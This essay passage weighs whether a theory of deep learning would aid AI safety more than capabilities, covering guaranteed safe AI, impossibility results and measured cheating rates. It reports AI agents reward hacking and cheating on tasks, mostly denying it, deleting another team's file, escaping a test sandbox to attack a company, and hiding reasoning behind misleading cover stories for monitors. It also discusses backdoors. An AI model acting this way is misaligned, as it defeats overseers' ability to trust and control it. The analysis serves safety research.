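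So far, researchers have proved weaker properties for larger networks. They can bound the average error of a model with 70 billion parameters, but the stability proofs in the competition are for a controller with 275 parameters.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI should have to supply a specification, a "world model" and a proof. The proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of showing that harm is impossible, and society would decide what limit is acceptable. The world model should cover every effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification, and should be conservative where there is uncertainty.

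They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade, and they credit the improvement to a deeper theory of civil engineering. As with the steam engine comparison, the figures don't separate the effect of theory from that of better materials and enforced codes.

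Some supporters would put a small, trusted checker between a powerful AI and the world. The AI would have to submit a proof with each plan or program, and the checker would reject anything without a valid proof. This avoids having to verify the AI's own network.

The proposal's critics include Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large to verify. A gatekeeper would largely avoid that objection. A harder objection to answer is that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

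Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a suggestion that DNA synthesis machines be required to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. Biologists don't know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, so nobody could write an adequate world model. Hatfield-Dodds says the proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson makes the related argument that the proposal goes far beyond how structural engineers use mathematical models to calculate the forces on a bridge, because it adds a formal definition of safety and expects very strong proofs. One commenter replied that physicists do have a complete account of the laws governing everyday matter, but this is a weak answer because knowing the laws doesn't let anyone calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body. A reader of a later defence,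 *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, which a specification against manipulation would need.

The best-funded test of these ideas, a programme launched in 2024 by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. It aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should work only through gatekeepers. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced the cancellation of a planned competition to develop specialised AI for this. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

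By May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs. The new director, Nora Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity.

Engineers have already achieved this narrower aim on a small scale. In an American military research programme, attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems that included a formally verified operating-system core, including one on a helicopter, but could not breach the verified parts. A programmer can state exactly what such software should do, and it interacts mostly with other software. The main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, and AI can now write them much faster.

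Making proofs easier to produce doesn't fix a bad specification. Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check carefully. The programme also plans to compare a system's surroundings with the model while the system runs, so that operators can tell when an assumption no longer holds.

### What cannot be done

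Bode and Shannon also proved limits, which helped engineers stop looking for designs that couldn't exist. Some results about AI establish similar limits, though most are less precise.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. People sometimes cite this proof to argue that verifying AI is impossible. In the same discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter replied that designers need a method only for the programs they design to be verifiable. The commenter is right on this narrow point. Nyquist's test doesn't cover every possible amplifier either, and engineers built the kind it does cover.

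Dalrymple and colleagues cite a more useful result, which shows that someone could plant a backdoor in a model so that finding it without knowing the trigger is as hard as breaking a code. Testing a finished model therefore can't rule out sabotage, so a company that worries about backdoors has to control who can alter the model and its training data.

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, analysed why language models state falsehoods. They considered how a model trained only to imitate text handles facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, the share of these facts it gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in that text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about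 20% of them wrong. This is because many facts appearing only once suggest that many others are missing.

A model can escape this limit by answering "I don't know", but common tests discourage that answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues suggest taking off points for wrong answers. With a penalty of three points, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" only if p is above 75%.

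This limit is useful to designers because it shows that better imitation of text won't remove such errors, and it points to a change that would reduce them. But while Bode's formula gave an engineer the maximum feedback for a particular amplifier, the 2025 result gives no such figure for a finished chatbot, which has had further training and can often look facts up.

### Measured rates in place of guarantees

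For most behaviour that people worry about, the available evidence is how often it happens in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

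These differences are large enough to matter to a buyer. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which could give it a reason to favour some of them, but it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the data.

The figures are less certain than the ranking suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a rate of 0.8% adds up over many tasks, as the risk of failure does over a long chain of repeaters. If each task carried that risk independently, an agent would have a 45% chance of completing 100 tasks without cheating.

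The rate can also change sharply with the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tested each agent separately would greatly underestimate how often they would cheat as a team.

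Nyquist's test has less of this problem, because engineers can use a measured loop response to predict how a linear amplifier will handle any signal. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting an agent's behaviour in a new setting from its behaviour in a test.

Testers can also miss cheating in the runs they examine. NIST searched records of earlier tests and found cheating in 0.3% of those from one cybersecurity benchmark, but it cautioned that its figures were detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited new runs on tasks from the same benchmark and found that 22 models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The difference, about 15% of attempts, is roughly 50 times NIST's figure. The models and test conditions differed, so better detection may explain only part of the gap.

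Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. With the strictest instructions, Kouremetis's measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a warning made it worse for four models. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

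Researchers can plant known loopholes in a task so that software can more reliably detect when an agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a standard set of programming tasks. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

A rate also leaves out how much damage each case does. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Each would count as one run with cheating.

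## Would a mature theory help safety more than it speeds up capabilities?

A mature theory would help safety more than it speeds up capabilities if developers need it to make models safe but can keep making them more capable without it. Recent progress suggests that capabilities don't depend on such a theory. It is less clear whether safety does, and the theory could arrive too late to help.

### What theorists expect

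In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan asked whether a better theory might be as useful for causing a disaster as for preventing one. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, replied that progress in capabilities had needed "essentially no theory". Murfet thought deep learning worked because it was "in some sense, easy". Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, had gained much less from experiments, so Murfet suspected it was a different kind of problem.

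Murfet's reason is that a model in an unfamiliar situation could keep its skills but lose its good behaviour. This could happen if training embeds patterns more deeply when they explain more of the training data. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain a huge number of examples, while the patterns that developers add to make a model behave well explain far fewer. Murfet credits the underlying idea to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and thinks theory could help settle the question.

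In an online comment, Murfet granted that theory could also improve the exponents in scaling laws, or let developers build the abilities of large models into smaller ones. Murfet wrote that theory research is probably harmful on balance if engineering alone stalls before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). But Murfet thought people already knew enough to reach AGI and not enough to align it, and concluded that "we have to take some risks".

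Hoogland argues that alignment and capabilities research use the same methods with different data:

| Training method | Data for capabilities | Data for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Text from the internet | Demonstrations of good behaviour |
| Rewarding good answers | Maths and coding problems that software can check | People's preferences between answers |
| Having a model revise its own training data | Maths and coding problems | Written moral principles |

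If this is right, a theory of how data shapes a model would help both safety and capabilities. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by a group that includes Murfet and Hoogland, argues that alignment needs such a theory because training favors simple solutions, as singular learning theory predicts, and this could be dangerous if the simple solution isn't the one developers intended.

For example, suppose a model could learn either to be honest or to tell graders what they want to hear, which is a simpler rule. The two rules disagree on one training example in 10,000, where the simpler rule has an extra loss of 1, so its average loss is 0.0001 higher. Suppose also that the learning coefficient λ is 5 for the simpler rule and 20 for honesty. Training favors the rule with the lower value of n × loss + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Honesty has the lower value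 only after about 2.2 million examples. If the developer makes the examples where the rules disagree 100 times more common, about 14,000 training examples in total are enough.

This calculation would be very useful for safety if it held for real training. But a developer could also use it to find out how much data a model needs to learn a difficult proof technique instead of a shortcut.

*SLT for AI Safety* (2025), which draws on the same group's work, concedes that progress of this kind "would not be enough to guarantee safety on its own" and would require more of other safety work.

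Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to improve safety and to bring practical benefits, such as better performance from the same computation and less trial and error. On safety, they argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate, and that theory could identify the quantities that matter. They can point to existing results for the practical benefits, but the safety benefits are mostly hopes.

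Their list of open problems is similarly mixed. Predicting scaling exponents and eliminating hyperparameters would mainly help people train models, while a formal definition of the features that networks learn would mainly help people inspect them.

### The case that understanding speeds up capabilities

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post, makes a detailed argument for this worry. Research on the internal mechanisms of networks could directly reveal a better design, inspire someone else to find one, or give developers tools for testing changes faster. The post cites two papers on improving capabilities whose authors confirmed that an interpretability result from Anthropic was a core motivation.

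Two papers are not many, and the post acknowledges that most advances came from trial and error and high-level insights. But it argues that the better interpretability gets at helping safety, the more it will probably help capabilities. If so, its small effect so far may only mean that it is still too weak to help either much. A single large discovery could also outweigh many harmless ones. For example, a better understanding of how networks store many concepts in the same units might make models ten times cheaper to run or train.

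Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers who gave opinions in the post, thought that reliably detecting deception would take a very deep understanding of language models, perhaps enough to write a program about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by hand, without training. Bushnaq expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements, because developers had found current designs mostly by guesswork.

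This argument is partly speculative, but the record of deep learning theory gives it some support, since scaling laws and muP have mainly made training cheaper. Hoogland's research organisation also acknowledged in *Announcing Timaeus* that fundamental progress in its field could accelerate capabilities "in the medium term".

### Four possibilities

Filan reduced the disagreement to two questions: is a lack of theory holding back capabilities, and is it holding back alignment? The possible answers give four cases, and the last column lists what researchers might expect to see in each.

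| Do capabilities need theory? | Does safety need theory? | What this implies | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Pursue theory | Engineering keeps improving models, but safety methods break down as models improve |
| Yes | No | Avoid theory or keep it secret | Capabilities stall, while ordinary safety methods keep working |
| Yes | Yes | Compare how much theory speeds up each | Both stall |
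| No | No | Compare how much theory speeds up each | Both keep improving through trial and error |

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers. The companies made this progress without a mature theory of deep learning. Such a theory could still speed up progress, but there is no sign that further gains in capabilities require it.

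The evidence on safety is mixed. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

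These accounts suggest that safety is falling behind, but not necessarily for lack of theory. Some of Mills's sources think the problem is fixable. None of the developers in Gray Swan's tests had a mature theory, yet some models cheated far less often than others, so ordinary engineering can probably help a lot. But a low cheating rate in one test may not carry over to other settings, as the experiments with groups of agents showed.

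This evidence best fits the first row of the table, though the fit is much more certain for capabilities than for safety. Murfet told Filan that the case for theory research would be weaker if experiments at the large laboratories made real progress on the core problems of alignment while capabilities appeared stuck.

Even if safety needs theory and capabilities don't, the theory has to be ready before dangerous AI is. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and a theory good enough to make it safe is eight years away. Theorists would have to work faster, or developers would have to delay dangerous AI by three years. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Those slowdowns would give theorists more time.

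If theory speeds up both safety and capabilities work, it matters how much it speeds up each. Suppose developers need six years to build dangerous AI and nine to learn how to make it safe. A theory that halves both times shortens the dangerous gap from three years to one and a half, but the gap also begins three years sooner. To close the gap, theory would have to speed up safety work at least 1.5 times as much as capabilities work.

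### Which results would favour safety?

A better optimizer or a better scaling exponent would clearly favour capabilities. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, and the best division between model size and data, the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as

1/C^0.178

where C is the amount of computation. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 49 times as much computation. If theorists found a way to raise the exponent by a fifth, it would take only about 26 times as much. The saving grows with each step, and halving the loss twice would take about 650 times as much computation instead of 2,400.

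A bound on how often rare failures happen would help safety more than capabilities, because it would do little for average performance. To show by testing, with 90% confidence, that a model fails disastrously less than once in a million conversations, a company needs 2.3 million representative conversations without such a failure. A theory that derived this bound from the model's weights and training could replace much of that testing.

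Researchers would also like to predict how a model will behave outside its training data. Hoogland describes a first step, based on a quantity called susceptibility. It measures how fast some behaviour changes as the mix of data changes:

new rate ≈ old rate + susceptibility × change in the data's share

Suppose an agent cheats on 2% of tasks and has a susceptibility of 0.5 to a certain kind of data. If that data's share rises by 2 percentage points, the formula predicts that cheating will rise to 3%. If the share rises by 80 points, it predicts 42%, but a linear prediction is unlikely to be accurate for so large a change. Hoogland hopes that adding a few more terms will be enough for larger changes. Safety researchers could use the formula to anticipate failures, and developers could use it to choose data that improves a model's maths.

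The results that favour safety may also be harder to get. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a critique of Simon and colleagues' paper, compared deep learning to physics. Many different substances behave like a gas, so physicists can predict that behaviour without knowing much about the molecules. But how easily a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that piece. Average loss seems more like gas behaviour, and a rare disastrous failure may be more like a fracture. If so, theorists will probably learn to predict performance long before they can predict the failures that matter most.

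Developers can also undermine a result that favours safety. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* warns that if researchers publish a test for deception, companies may train models to pass it. The models could then pass while remaining deceptive in ways the test doesn't cover. The post recommends keeping some tests in reserve.

### Can researchers separate the two?

The most sceptical view is that nobody can advance safety theory without advancing capabilities. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* similarly warns that successfully using interpretability for safety could also help capabilities. Hoogland's table of shared methods also supports this concern.

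But a result can help both safety and capabilities without helping them equally. Stephen Casper, another contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, noted that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret also make them worse at their tasks. Developers have little commercial reason to adopt these techniques, so publishing them carries less risk. Neel Nanda expected a real understanding of networks to help with both, but thought pursuing it was still far better than most capabilities research.

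Researchers can act on such differences when they choose projects. Murfet told Filan that the group working on singular learning theory favours directions with a good balance between alignment and capabilities, but has no systematic way to judge that balance. Judging it is especially hard in theoretical work, because one breakthrough can explain many things at once. Murfet admitted that a discovery could make the group's judgements look foolish within six months.

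Researchers can also limit who sees a result. The 2023 post suggests sharing risky findings only with a small trusted group and publishing safer ones widely. Limiting access means fewer people can check or build on the work, but researchers can't take back a result after publishing it. Bushnaq thought researchers should set up agreements and habits for sharing sensitive results before they needed them. Nanda put more weight on choosing good projects, and worried that too much caution would paralyse the field.

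Secrecy would also do little to slow a company that made the discovery itself. It works best when safety researchers outside the leading companies find something those companies don't already know.

### A proof as permission to deploy

A safety guarantee can also increase risk by leading a company to use a model more widely. Control theory had this effect when it let designers build fighters that no pilot could fly unaided. Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest internal models can be safely released. A convincing proof of safety would remove a major reason for holding those models back.

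Suppose a company accepts at most one serious failure a year. Its tests show that a model fails at most once in a million tasks, so the company allows a million tasks a year. Researchers then prove that the failure rate is below one in a billion, and the company allows a billion tasks a year. The expected number of failures covered by the proof is still at most one a year.

Suppose the model also fails once in 100 million tasks in a way the specification left out. This would happen about once a century at a million tasks a year, but about ten times a year at a billion. People would then suffer more failures than before, even though the proof is correct. They would also get a thousand times as much use out of the model, which could be worth a great deal if it does something like medical research.

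Whether the proof makes people safer depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have kept the model unreleased, the proof leads to a release that exposes more people to whatever the specification missed. A requirement for proof could prevent harm if the company would have released the model anyway, which is a realistic possibility because employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A failed proof would at least give those employees concrete evidence to cite.

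Companies also run models internally, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A proof that an agent can't escape from its test environment would therefore be valuable even if the company never released the agent. To keep that benefit, a company or regulator should permit only the uses that the proof covers. This proof, for example, wouldn't justify letting the agent give medical advice.

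### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

AI is quickly reducing the work needed to prove theorems. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 150 years, but they had a precise statement of it the whole time, whereas nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a chatbot not to harm people.

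Faster proofs save the most time where proving is most of the work. Suppose a team needs 10 months to specify and model a secure piece of software and 90 months to prove that it works. If AI makes the proof 100 times faster, the project shrinks from 100 months to 10.9. If another team needs 90 months to specify and model safe behaviour for a chatbot and 10 months for the proof, the same speedup shortens its project from 100 months to 90.1.

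Capabilities researchers already have a precise target, a lower loss with the same computation, and they can measure whether a new method works. Mathematics that takes little effort to produce may therefore help them sooner than it helps most safety researchers, though software security is an important exception.

AI could also help write specifications, for example by finding cases that people forgot. But people would still have to check that the specifications match what they intend, especially because models trained with rewards often learn to get the reward without doing the intended task. Suppose a specification forbids an agent from running the delete command on another team's files. The agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them with blanks, and a proof that it meets the specification would be valid.

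AI may also work out much of the theory of deep learning, since agents can run experiments quickly. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it, which would make human work on theory pointless. They reply that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone.

Their other reply, which matters more for safety, is that people who oversee AI need a theory they can understand, unless they are willing to let AI systems oversee themselves.
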